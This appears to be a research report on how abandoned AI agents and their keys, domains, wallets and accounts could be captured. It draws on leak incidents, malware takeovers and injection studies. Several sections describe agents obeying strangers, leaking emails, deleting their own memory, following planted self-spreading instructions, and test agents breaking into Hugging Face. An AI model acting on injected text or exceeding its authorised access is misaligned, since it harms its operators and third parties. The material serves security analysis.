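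Abandonment probably matters most after a key leaks, because nobody cancels it. GitHub and Amazon provide a partial safeguard. In the Codatus test, GitHub reported the leaked keys to Amazon, which restricted them between 4.5 and 9 hours after exposure. The first thieves had arrived hours earlier, and Help Net Security notes that the restriction blocks only some kinds of misuse. The customer still has to cancel the key, and an abandoned agent's operator won't read Amazon's warning.

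Even operators who are still around often don't cancel leaked keys. In January 2026, GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaked passwords and keys, retested a set that had worked in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*). In August 2026, Truffle Security examined leaked AWS keys that were still live, and Amazon gave an exact creation date for 2,903 of them. Half were more than five years old, and in 86% of cases the owner had never created a newer key to replace the leaked one. Truffle Security's sample included only keys that still worked, so it doesn't show how often owners cancel them.

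Thieves find keys within minutes, yet many old keys still work. Thieves most likely check most keys and then do nothing noticeable with them, because the account has little in it or the key permits very little. An owner who received a large bill would presumably have cancelled the key. Many thieves may therefore have tried a key that still works, and its age is weak evidence of whether anyone has copied it.

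### The US cyber agency's keys

A leak at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is an apparent counterexample to these fast takeovers. On 13 November 2025, a CISA contractor created a public GitHub repository called "Private-CISA". KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that it contained administrator keys to three of the agency's AWS accounts and plain-text passwords for dozens of its internal systems. The contractor had switched off the GitHub feature that blocks publishing keys, and seems to have used the repository to copy files between work and home computers.

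The repository stayed public for six months. GitGuardian reported the leak on 14 May 2026, according to its *How we got a CISA GitHub leak taken down in 26 hours*, and the repository went offline the next day. The AWS keys kept working for another 48 hours. Another key, which gave access to all of CISA's code on GitHub, still worked on 20 May.

CISA's July review found no evidence that anyone had used the exposed credentials outside the agency's own environments, or that the leak had compromised its mission systems or customer data, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Details Lessons Learned From GitHub Credentials Leak*. KrebsOnSecurity adds that CISA based this on detailed logs, which are better evidence than an absence of complaints.

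But at least one outsider did log in. Philippe Caturegli, the founder of a security consultancy, told KrebsOnSecurity that he had tested the AWS keys only to see whether they worked, and that they opened three accounts at a high level of privilege. His login is hard to reconcile with CISA's statement unless the agency counts a login to its own AWS accounts as use inside its environments. If it does, the statement rules out less than it seems to, and CISA's finding that no data was compromised is stronger evidence.

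Dylan Ayrey, who created a widely used tool for finding leaked keys, told KrebsOnSecurity that criminals or foreign governments had probably noticed the repository too, since they watch the same GitHub feed as his company. That is a reasonable guess, but nobody, including Ayrey, has offered evidence that the keys were misused, and it seems more likely than not that there was no serious misuse.

If so, that is surprising, because thieves in the tests arrived within minutes. Part of the explanation is that not everything was exposed for the full six months. Ayrey's company found that the contractor added some of the most sensitive material only in late April 2026, about three weeks before the repository went offline. Another possible reason is that the AWS keys belonged to GovCloud, a separate version of AWS for government work. GovCloud keys don't work on the ordinary service, so a scanner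 that tests every key there would have discarded them as invalid. Some thieves may also have recognised where the keys came from and suspected a trap. Guillaume Valadon, the GitGuardian researcher who reported the leak, thought at first that the files were fake.

CISA was using the systems throughout, so this was not an abandoned resource. But the repository's owner didn't respond to warnings for six months. KrebsOnSecurity reports that nine automated emails about the exposed keys went unanswered before anyone reached the agency another way. GitGuardian could eventually contact CISA directly and through a journalist, but with an abandoned agent there may be nobody to contact except the companies that issued its keys.

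### Malware that outlived its controllers

Some malware is more like an abandoned agent than a domain or a key is, because it keeps running and checking for instructions after its controllers have gone. Each infected machine regularly contacts a control address, the domain or IP address from which it receives instructions. If the controllers give up that address, someone else can take it.

A variant of PlugX, a spying program that researchers link to Chinese hackers, spread by copying itself onto USB sticks. The infected machines all reported to one IP address, which the French security company Sekoia obtained for $7 in September 2023 (*Unplugging PlugX*, 2024). The worm had first appeared almost four years earlier. It isn't clear how much of that time the address had been free, but the worm had kept spreading with no one in charge of it.

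Between 90,000 and 100,000 different internet addresses contacted Sekoia's server every day, and about 2.5 million did so over six months. The number of computers could be higher or lower, because an office can share one address and a laptop can use several in a week, but Sekoia still received connections from a very large number of them for $7.

Sekoia could have sent these computers commands, including one that made the worm delete itself. Sending that command would have meant changing files on other people's computers in more than 170 countries, so Sekoia offered the method to national authorities instead. French authorities began a clean-up in July 2024, and the US Justice Department announced in January 2025 that the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,200 American computers. A criminal who had spent the $7 first could have used the same access to install something else. Malware that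 accepts only commands digitally signed by its controller would have been harder to take over this way.

*Backdooring Your Backdoors* (2025) describes how the security company watchTowr looked for more cases by buying more than 40 expired domains, many for about $20 each. Hackers had used these domains to keep track of web shells, small programs they leave on a server so that they can get back in. More than 4,000 hacked systems were still contacting the domains, including some that belonged to governments and universities. watchTowr passed the domains to the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit group that holds such domains to keep them from criminals.

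Some of the web shells had a hidden feature that reported each new break-in to the shell's author, giving the author access to servers that other hackers had broken into. Whoever bought the author's old domain inherited all of that access. watchTowr paid around $20 per domain, roughly the ordinary registration fee, so nobody else can have been competing for these names at the time. Drop-catchers judge a name mostly by how it looks and who links to it, and would have had no easy way to tell that thousands of hacked servers would take commands from its owner.

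watchTowr then tried the same thing with storage buckets, which are named folders on Amazon's cloud service. When a customer deleted a bucket, its name became available to any other customer, even if software elsewhere still fetched files from it. In *8 Million Requests Later, We Made The SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack Look Amateur* (2025), watchTowr describes registering about 150 abandoned bucket names for a total of $420.85. Over two months the buckets received more than 8 million requests, including requests for software updates and ready-made virtual machines. Amazon later blocked those names so that nobody could register them again.

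Defenders took control first in all three cases, but that is partly because defenders publish their takeovers, while a criminal has every reason to keep quiet about taking over an old control address. The published cases also favour resources that stayed unclaimed long enough for a researcher to find them, so we can't use them to estimate how long a typical control address stays unclaimed.

They do show that a valuable resource can sit unclaimed when nobody knows it is there. The .com registry publishes its upcoming deletions and GitHub publishes its changes, and automated programs take valuable resources from both almost at once. There is no equivalent list of abandoned agents. An agent that trades on a blockchain is easier to find because its transactions are public, and the snipers in Spore.fun needed only to watch the wallets. The price-watching agent's server and mailbox give no outward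 sign that their operator has gone.

The storage buckets also suggest that an agent can be captured even if its own domain hasn't expired and its keys are safe. Many agents download tools, instructions or data from addresses that other people control. If one of those addresses lapses, whoever registers it next can decide what the agent receives.

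## Can an agent be captured while its accounts and domains are still valid?

Someone who wants to use the price-watching agent can email it on the first day, without waiting until about day 280 to get its domain name. An agent reads emails, web pages and files as part of its work, and it may treat something written there as an instruction.

This can happen because a language model receives everything as one run of text, including the operator's instructions, the agent's memory files and emails from strangers, and it has no dependable way to tell which parts it should obey. Shapira and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is a structural feature of these agents that developers can't fix as they would an ordinary bug.

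An injection is direct if the attacker types it into a chat with the model, and indirect if it arrives inside something the agent reads while working. Indirect injections probably matter more for abandoned agents, since strangers can't usually open a chat with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an email with a hidden instruction to forward the last month's messages, which an agent might obey when it summarises the inbox. The sender could send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing which belonged to agents, so they wouldn't need a list of abandoned agents.

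Attackers have already used injection against an agent that ran without supervision. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an agent that the developers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, had set up to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone could start it by filing a report. In January 2026 an attacker filed one with an instruction hidden in its title. After exploiting several other weaknesses, the attacker got a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed an unwanted copy of OpenClaw on thousands of computers. Cline's developers were still active, but nobody was checking what the agent read.

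The rest of the evidence also comes from agents in use or from test agents, not from abandoned ones.

### Obeying strangers

*Agents of Chaos*, a two-week test of OpenClaw agents by Shapira and colleagues, presents eleven case studies, most of them failures by the agents. Many of the failures took no technical skill to cause. The agents ran commands and moved files for people their owners had never mentioned, as long as the request looked harmless. One agent, Ash, gave a stranger a list of 124 emails after he said he was short of time, then sent him the full text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number in an email, but handed over the whole email, number included, when the researcher asked for that instead.

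The most serious case began when a researcher changed their Discord display name to match Ash's owner's. In a channel where Ash had already dealt with this person, it checked the account's permanent ID and refused. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as its owner. It then deleted its memory and instruction files, changed its own name and reassigned administrator access. Little of the original agent remained, but the researcher never had the login to Ash's machine, so this was steering rather than a full takeover.

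Many other attacks failed. One researcher used encoded text, an image and fake system settings to try to make an agent spread hidden instructions to other agents, but the agent refused every version. Another agent wouldn't alter stored emails directly, although it was technically able to. Two agents rejected an email whose sender claimed to be their owner and said an impostor had taken over his accounts.

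We can't estimate from these results how often such attacks work, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and stopped once they had found one. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice not to let strangers talk to an agent and removed its default limits on tools. But a failed attempt is weak evidence of safety, since several researchers tried to impersonate Ash's owner before one found a version that worked.

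The owners' presence made a difference. One researcher spent more than an hour making Ash apologise for a breach of privacy, until it deleted some of its memories and agreed to leave the server. Ash's owner then said it could stay, and it immediately agreed. The two agents that received the email about an impostor asked their owner on Discord whether he was still himself, and he answered.

An abandoned agent would get no answer from its operator. It might keep refusing, which would be safe, or it might give in to the only person still talking to it. Giving in seems quite likely for agents like these, because Shapira and colleagues found that they tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most urgently, recently or forcefully, and once the operator has gone, that person is always an outsider.

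### Instructions that stay

Text that an agent reads in one session normally has no effect on the next. An instruction planted in its memory or instruction files is an exception, because an OpenClaw agent reloads those files every time it starts.

One of the researchers persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for its Discord server and to keep a link to the document in memory. The document was on GitHub, where the researcher could keep editing it. The researcher later added special days with their own rules, including one on which Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded the rules after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and it sent the link to another agent without being asked.

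Planted instructions can also spread by themselves if they tell each agent to pass them on. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AgentWorm* on a closed network of OpenClaw agents. The instructions took hold, ran and spread in 63% of 2,250 trials. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi K2.5, the model behind Ash, to 84% with MiniMax M2.5. The instructions passed through as many as five agents in a row, the most the experiment allowed. In a separate test, the planted text survived five restarts in all 90 infected agents. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) got instructions to spread through chains of three agents, including between different agent programs, with no human action after the first message. The agents' own timers triggered each step.

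Both teams tested isolated agents running models that are now old, so current models may resist better. Simple restrictions also worked. Planted instructions didn't persist in agents that couldn't write files, and Zhang and colleagues stopped their attack completely by turning on OpenClaw's sandbox, which separates the agent from the rest of its machine.

In their projections, about 95% of 40,000 agents using Kimi K2.5 would end up infected if owners cleaned 5% of the infected agents in each round of contacts, and about 37% if they cleaned half. The projections assume that every agent meets five others per round, which is probably far too many for most private agents. But nobody cleans an abandoned agent, so once infected it would stay infected for as long as it ran.

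### Open control panels

Some agents can be taken over without persuasion. OpenClaw has a browser-based control panel. According to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, only the machine running the agent can reach this panel by default, but some operators expose it to the whole internet.

An outsider can almost fully take over an agent through a badly configured panel. In a post on X reported by Krebs on Security, Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security by trying to break in, wrote that the outsider can read the agent's complete configuration, including every credential it uses, send messages as the operator, and change what the operator sees. O'Reilly found hundreds of servers with such panels in a quick search.

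Later counts were much higher, but they measured something broader. Censys, which scans the internet for connected machines, found 21,639 exposed copies of OpenClaw on 31 January 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard counted 40,214, and longform.social reports that Censys counted 63,070 on 31 March.

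Censys made its January count by searching for the title of the panel's web page. A match shows that a stranger can reach the panel, but not that it opens without a password. SecurityScorecard considered 63% of the copies it found vulnerable and linked 549 of them to earlier breaches. The totals also depend on the method. According to longform.social, another search engine, Shodan, finds only a fraction as many because it counts only machines that name the software when they reply.

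None of these scans recorded whether anyone still used the agents. Zhang and colleagues cite the OpenClaw project's own figure of more than 40,000 active copies in April, while Censys had found about 63,000 exposed copies just before. If both numbers are roughly right, at least some of the exposed copies were probably inactive. However, the project's figure may leave out many installations.

Outsiders are looking for these agents. A decoy server run for the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded 52 requests related to OpenClaw and other AI tools between 10 March and 13 April 2026. Claw Times describes a hacker who offered to sell access to a chief executive's computer, including the executive's OpenClaw agent. The hacker pointed out that the executive was still using the agent, so a buyer would keep getting new information. An abandoned agent would be worth less to that kind of buyer.

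### How often injection works now

Anthropic, OpenAI and the security company PromptArmor have published recent success rates for prompt injection, but they ran different tests. Anthropic's figures include a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, which uses 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models in public contests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's own results. In *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio.

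| Test | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, one attempt (Anthropic) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% |
| Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts (Anthropic) | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan, up to 15 attempts (Anthropic) | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| OpenAI's indirect attacks (Cross) | GPT-6 Sol | 2.9% |
| Office tasks (PromptArmor) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| Office tasks (PromptArmor) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
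| Office tasks (PromptArmor) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |
| Office tasks (PromptArmor) | Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |

PromptArmor sells protection against these attacks and set out to find ones that work on the best models, so its reported success rates may be higher than an ordinary attacker would achieve. Even so, the rates differ greatly between models, so an abandoned agent's chances of resisting depend heavily on which model its operator chose.

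Defences have improved quickly in some settings. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. In Anthropic's September test of the same kind of work, only two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. The two tests may have used different tasks or attacks, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall. OpenAI's progress on indirect attacks looks slower. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that these attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in August and 2.9% of the time against GPT-6 Sol in October.

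Attackers who adapt to their target do much better. Gray Swan also built an automated attacker for coding tasks and trained it on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. It made 200 attempts at each scenario against Fable 5.1. Overall, 57% of the attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Adding safeguards that check incoming text for injections cut the success rate to 13%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

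All the successful attacks without those safeguards were on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic passes a request to that model when a filter suspects that it involves hacking, which happened to about 64% of the requests. Fable 5.1 resisted the attack in all 2,826 requests that it answered itself. That is encouraging for the newest models, but an agent's security can depend on a model that its operator did not choose.

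Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each email had an independent 2.9% chance of success, 24 emails would give an attacker about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Repetition helps an attacker, but less than this calculation suggests, because attempts aren't independent when some agents resist nearly all of them and others are easily compromised. At 17.8% per attempt, the same calculation predicts a 99% chance of success within 25 attempts, but VentureBeat reports that the rate for Opus 4.6 had reached only 78.6% by the 200th.

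### What changes when nobody is watching

Anthropic considers Gray Swan's adaptive test harsher than real life, partly because real attackers don't know how their target is set up and partly because repeated attempts make it more likely that someone will notice. The second reason is much weaker for an abandoned agent. Its mail provider might block a suspicious sender, and its model provider might spot the attack, but nobody reads its inbox or logs, and nobody cancels its keys after a successful attack.

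Nobody updates an abandoned agent's model, so the agent stays as vulnerable as it was while attackers find new methods. In PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded 91.4% of the time against Grok 4.5 but only 33.3% of the time against the newer Grok 4.7. Newer models aren't always safer, though. Attacks succeeded more often against Kimi K3.1 Pro (50.0%) than against Kimi K3 (31.4%).

Many abandoned agents will still be hard to reach by message. If the price-watching agent had no mailbox and read only figures from one exchange, an outsider would have to tamper with the exchange's data to influence it. A dormant agent reads nothing until something starts it, although a stranger can start some of them with an unsigned web request. An agent that needs its operator's approval before it spends money will wait indefinitely unless an outsider convincingly impersonates the operator.

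Steering may also last only one session. If the agent doesn't save the instruction, the captor has to succeed again in the next session. That limits a captor who wants lasting control, but not one who wants the money in the agent's wallet, because a single transfer is enough and no one can reverse it.

Outsiders can also disable an agent without capturing it. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher overloaded a mail server with ten emails that each carried a large attachment. If every email triggered the price-watching agent at a cost of 20 cents, 1,500 emails would use up its $300 of model credit. A clumsy attacker might therefore use up the agent's credit before managing to steer it.

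With that $300, the agent normally runs for 31 days, and an email can steer it only during that time. An exposed control panel would remain reachable until day 111, when the money for the server runs out, and nobody would fix its security flaws before then. Somebody who got in on day 100 would find an agent that had stopped acting more than two months earlier, but they could copy its keys or pay for a new model and restart it.

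## What are an agent's compute, credentials and reputation worth to a captor?

Most captors want money, so they will go after an agent only if they expect to take more than they spend on finding it, getting in and keeping hold of it. Capture pays when

p × (V − H) > F + A

where p is the chance that an attempt works, V is what the captor takes if it does, H is the cost of holding the agent afterwards, F is the cost of finding it and A is the cost of the attempt. Defenders don't follow this test. Sekoia paid $7 for PlugX's old control address and made nothing from it.

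Finding an agent may well be the most expensive part of capturing it. Suppose a thief emails a hidden instruction to many inboxes at a tenth of a cent each, and one inbox in 10,000 belongs to an agent that can move money. Both numbers are guesses, but they put the cost of reaching one such agent at $10. If 2.9% of those agents obey, the rate OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Sol, each success costs $10 ÷ 0.029, or about $345. The scheme then loses money unless the average wallet holds more than that. A thief who already had the addresses of such agents would pay only about three cents per success.

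Most of the available evidence on prices and thefts is about accounts and agents still in use. The main exception is a study of expired Ethereum names, which covers abandoned names but not abandoned agents.

### Model access

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) provides the fullest evidence on LLMjacking, drawing on break-ins handled this year by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Muncaster (2026) quotes its main figures in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*: fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone shut the thieves out.

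*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes the most extreme case. A thief who supplied keys to Jet Night, a service that resells model access, made more than 500,000 calls on one company's account in under eight hours and left it with nearly $1 million in charges. That is almost $2 a call, about ten times what the price-watching agent spends each time it wakes. If a thief ran up charges that quickly on the agent's account, its $300 of model credit would last about nine seconds.

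The thief earned much less than the victim lost. Jet Night sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, and Google believes the service can profit only by using stolen keys. Markovic doesn't say how many subscribers Jet Night has, but at about 67 cents each for the eight hours of the theft, even 10,000 subscribers would have paid only about $6,700, less than 1% of the victim's bill. The thief probably received only part of that, because Google has begun to see one group steal the keys and another resell the access.

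*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that another reseller, CloseRouter, also charged far less than the official price. Its rate for GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, was $0.053 per million input tokens, just under 5% of the official $1.12. CloseRouter may not have used stolen keys for this, since anyone can download GLM and run it. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also warns that resellers may pass requests to a worse model than the customer paid for, and *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines such false claims. Still, 5% of the official price is a reasonable guess at what stolen access sells for, and the thief's share would be smaller.

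How much a thief can take depends more on the account's spending limit than on its owner's normal usage. *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* (Maruccia) describes three developers in Mexico who usually paid $180 a month until somebody got hold of their key and ran up about $82,000 in two days. Unit 42 explains that many providers don't cap usage and send the bill afterwards. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several of Google's cases, the thieves switched on model services that the victim had never used. The cloud account behind an abandoned agent could therefore be valuable even if the agent cost only a few cents a day to run.

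The price-watching agent's credit is prepaid, so a thief with its key can use at most $300. At 5% of the official price, that sells for $15. If the account were topped up automatically from a working bank card, the thief could take much more. Usage as large as the Mexican developers' bill would sell for about $4,100 at the same rate.

Victims usually end these thefts when they notice the charges. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because companies cancelled the keys it was using. One thief in Google's study watched the victim's billing page to track the theft's cost, and kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to avoid controls. An abandoned agent's key should be easier to keep, because its operator won't cancel it. A thief who spent slowly might keep it for months, but an employer's finance department or a card issuer could still notice a sudden large bill.

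Some thieves use the access themselves. Pogorelec describes MONST3R-AI, an automated hacking tool for sale on a criminal forum. The buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, a budget and a list of targets, and the keys' owners pay for the model that does the hacking. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight, the security company that studied the forum, could not verify this.

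Another attacker's tool takes over models that their owners have left open to the internet. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Symantec caught it with a decoy that looked like an unprotected model server. The tool sent the decoy its full instructions, which were to search for new targets, break in, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, continuing for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The decoy didn't carry any of this out, so the episode shows what the attackers intended but not how well the tool works.

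Stolen access is worth more to these attackers than its resale price, because it hides their identity and a provider would ban any account they opened themselves. It also reduces F and A in the captor's test, because earlier victims pay for the search for new ones.

But ordinary model access is often free. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* lists companies with a permanent free tier that requires no payment card. One of them, Mistral, allows a billion tokens a month, about 33 times what the price-watching agent uses. An agent that runs a small open-weight model has little computing power worth stealing, and a thief would want the agent mainly to stay anonymous.

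### Accounts and wallets

Criminals sell logins as well as model access. Two security companies that monitor criminal markets, SOCRadar (*Dark Web Price Index 2026*, 2026) and Kaspersky, give prices for several kinds of account that an agent might have.

| Type of access | SOCRadar | Kaspersky |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency account | $100 to over $1,000 | $60 to $400 |
| Bank login | $200 to over $1,000 | $70 to $2,000 |
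| Payment account, such as PayPal | About $100 | – |
| Social media account | $20 to $50 | – |
| Account with a large general website | – | $0.90 on average |
| Access to a company's network | Hundreds to six figures | – |

Cloud logins have been surprisingly cheap. IBM's security researchers found that the average price fell from $11.74 in 2022 to $10.23 in 2024 (Nadeau, 2024). A $10 login could in principle lead to a $1 million bill, so most of the logins on sale must be worth far less than that. Many probably no longer work or only give access to accounts with strict limits, and buyers can't easily tell which ones.

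SOCRadar says that freshly stolen logins can sell for several times as much as older ones because they are more likely to work. An abandoned agent's logins may be an exception, since they can be months old and still valid. A seller who could prove that they still work would get a better price.

A thief with the key to a full cryptocurrency wallet would empty the wallet rather than sell the key at these prices. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes such a key as a bearer asset, meaning that whoever has it controls the money. SOCRadar puts the usual fee for laundering money at about 2%, so the thief would keep nearly all of it.

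The documented theft that most resembles the capture of an unclaimed wallet happened in May 2026. Bankr, a service that makes cryptocurrency transfers in response to posts on X, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the money.

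An attacker unlocked transfers from a Grok-linked crypto wallet by sending it a membership token, then posted a coded message that led Grok to request a transfer. Bankr sent the attacker three billion units of the cryptocurrency DRB, which OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values at $150,000 to $200,000.

The attacker later returned about 80% of the money. A group from the DRB community said he offered to do so only after they had identified him. If he kept the rest, he made $30,000 to $40,000. An abandoned agent might have no community to pursue the thief. But most abandoned agents wouldn't be as busy or famous as Grok, and their wallets would be harder to find.

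AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost a similar amount in March 2025. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* records a loss of 55.5 ETH, then worth about $106,200. An attacker reportedly got into the agent's control dashboard at 2:00 a.m. UTC and queued two prompts telling it to send the money. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the team then paused the dashboard and moved its keys. If the agent had been abandoned, the attacker could have returned for any money that arrived later.

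Both attackers succeeded by steering the agent, so neither needed a copy of the wallet's key. Both cases involved six-figure sums, and smaller thefts rarely make the news, so these cases are a poor guide to what a captor would get from a typical agent's wallet.

### Names and reputations

A name can bring its new owner money if people keep sending payments to it. The Ethereum Name Service lets people send cryptocurrency to a name such as gold.eth instead of a long address. If the owner doesn't renew a name, anyone can register it after a 90-day grace period. For the next 21 days, a buyer must pay a premium that falls from $100 million to zero.

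Muzammil, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Panning for gold.eth*, point out that payments to an expired name still reach the old owner's wallet until somebody else registers the name and points it at their own. None of the popular wallet programs they tried warned users that a name had expired.

They collected records for 3.1 million names. New owners had taken over 241,283 of them after they expired, and another 1.17 million had expired without getting a new owner. About 17% of expired names were therefore taken over, close to the 16.5% that Lauinger and colleagues found for ordinary domains, although the two studies followed names for different lengths of time.

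Buyers preferred names that had received more money. The previous owners of re-registered names had received $69,980 on average, compared with $21,400 for a random sample of expired names that nobody else took. Both groups had received almost the same number of payments, 25 and 24, so the payments for re-registered names were larger on average, though a few very large ones may account for much of the difference. Buyers also liked memorable names. Re-registered names were about eight times as likely to be a dictionary word.

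The researchers identified 2,633 payments, averaging $4,700, that people seem to have sent to a name's new owner by mistake. They total about $12.4 million, or $51 for each re-registered name. A name of five or more letters costs $5 a year before transaction fees, so buying expired names may have been profitable on average. But the payments went to at most about 1% of the re-registered names, and the other buyers gained nothing this way. Few buyers seem to have resold their names either, since they listed only 8% of them on OpenSea, the largest marketplace.

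An agent that sells a service and takes payment through an Ethereum name would be an attractive target, because its customers might keep paying after it was abandoned. The price-watching agent has no customers, so even if it had an Ethereum name, a buyer would want the name only for the word itself.

A captor can also use a trusted name to sell something worthless. In October 2024 hackers hijacked the phone number of Andy Ayrey, who created the agent Truth Terminal, and used it to take over his X account. *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token* (Thuo, 2024) reports that they promoted a new coin from the account and made about $600,000 before the price fell by 98%. The hackers took over Ayrey's account rather than the agent's, but the account was worth stealing because the agent was famous.

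More famous accounts don't always earn hackers more. Whale Alert's *Hackers compromise SpaceX and Starlink X accounts to promote SCATMAN memecoin* (2026) reports that the same trick brought in about $135,000 in July 2026, although SpaceX has far more followers than Ayrey. Ayrey's followers were probably more likely to buy a new coin, and buyers may have become more cautious since 2024. An agent with a small following among cryptocurrency traders could be a better target than a much more famous one.

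A reputation on X is of little use anywhere else. ERC-8004, the standard for registering agents on Ethereum, is meant to let an agent carry its reputation between services. One registry holds the agents' identity tokens and another holds feedback from their clients. The feedback is tied to the token's number, not its owner, so a captor who acquires the token also acquires the feedback. The captor can then change the payout address, and clients who rely on the registry would pay the captor.

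Nobody seems to have documented a sale of an agent's reviews. Old human accounts do have a market. SOCRadar says aged social media accounts cost more, and Kaspersky lists age among the factors that affect an account's price. Agents' reviews are probably worth much less for now, because most registered agents look like placeholders and anyone with a few spare wallets can review their own agent. A captor has no reason to pay more for a reputation than it would cost to fake one. An ERC-8004 token never expires, so a captor can't wait for it to become available and needs the key to the wallet that holds it.

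### What the price-watching agent is worth

Suppose the price-watching agent's wallet holds $2,000 for trading. The agent's assets might be worth the following to a captor on the day its operator disappears. These figures are illustrative, and most are based on prices for other kinds of accounts.

| Asset | Worth to a captor | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet holding $2,000 | $1,960 | The thief pays 2% to launder the money |
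| Model credit of $300 | $15 | It sells for 5% of the official price |
| Server login, with $600 paid towards server and data | $10 | It sells for the average price of a stolen cloud login in 2024 |
| Public account | $20 | The account is new, so it sells at the bottom of SOCRadar's range |
| Mailbox | $1 | It sells for about Kaspersky's average for a general website account |
| Domain name | $0 | The name is young and few sites link to it |
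| Total | $2,006 | |

The wallet makes up 98% of the total. It also lasts longer than the model credit, which the agent uses up by day 31. But the wallet's key is on the server, and the money to pay for the server runs out on day 111. If the host then deletes the disk and there is no other copy of the key, nobody can take the $2,000.

A captor who has the key can empty the wallet immediately, or leave the money for the agent to trade with and collect the profits. Waiting another day pays only if

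daily return on the money > daily chance of losing it to someone else

Almost any thief would take the agent's money at once rather than leave it invested. At a return of 10% a year, or about 0.03% a day, the captor would have to expect to keep control of the money for roughly ten years to make waiting worthwhile. The size of the wallet doesn't change this, because it affects both options equally. Once the prepaid credit is gone, the captor must also pay the agent's running costs of $15 a day, which is 0.75% of $2,000.

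Keeping an agent running makes more sense when its income depends on something the captor can't remove and sell. An agent with a good record on a freelance site might make about $90 per project at Fable 5.2's estimated success rate and costs. Its login might sell for less than that, so a captor could earn more by leaving the agent at work and redirecting its clients' payments. A company agent can also be worth keeping, because the employer pays its bills and the agent keeps receiving new documents. The captor would have to deal with expired logins and retired models, as the operator once did, and those costs count towards H.

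A captor has reason to try much harder for an agent that holds a lot of money. The surviving Spore.fun agent had $114,072 in a wallet that anyone could look up. A 5% chance of getting it would be worth about $5,700 to a thief, although the agent ran inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which should make its key hard to copy.

If the price-watching agent's wallet were empty, the rest would be worth $46, and the captor would need four separate sales to get it. A person would hardly spend an hour on that, and the mass email would lose money at $345 per success. An automated scanner that had already found the agent's settings file could take the model key at almost no extra cost, and it would probably do so and ignore everything else. The agent would then stop once the thief had used up its credit.

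Many abandoned agents probably have even less, such as a few dollars of credit and a mailbox. If their keys haven't leaked and their servers aren't open to the internet, captors may well leave them alone because finding them costs more than they are worth. That could change as attacks get cheaper. If the thief's emails cost a tenth as much, each success would cost about $35, and even the agent with the empty wallet might be worth capturing.

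## How soon could an unattended agent act on its own?

If nobody captures the price-watching agent, it keeps following its old instructions until its credit runs out. In that time it could still do something nobody asked for, as agents with operators did several times in 2026, once within a day of starting. Sustaining itself would be a much bigger step, and the best evidence for that comes from laboratories. Nobody seems to have documented an abandoned agent doing either.

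### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each one to work alone.

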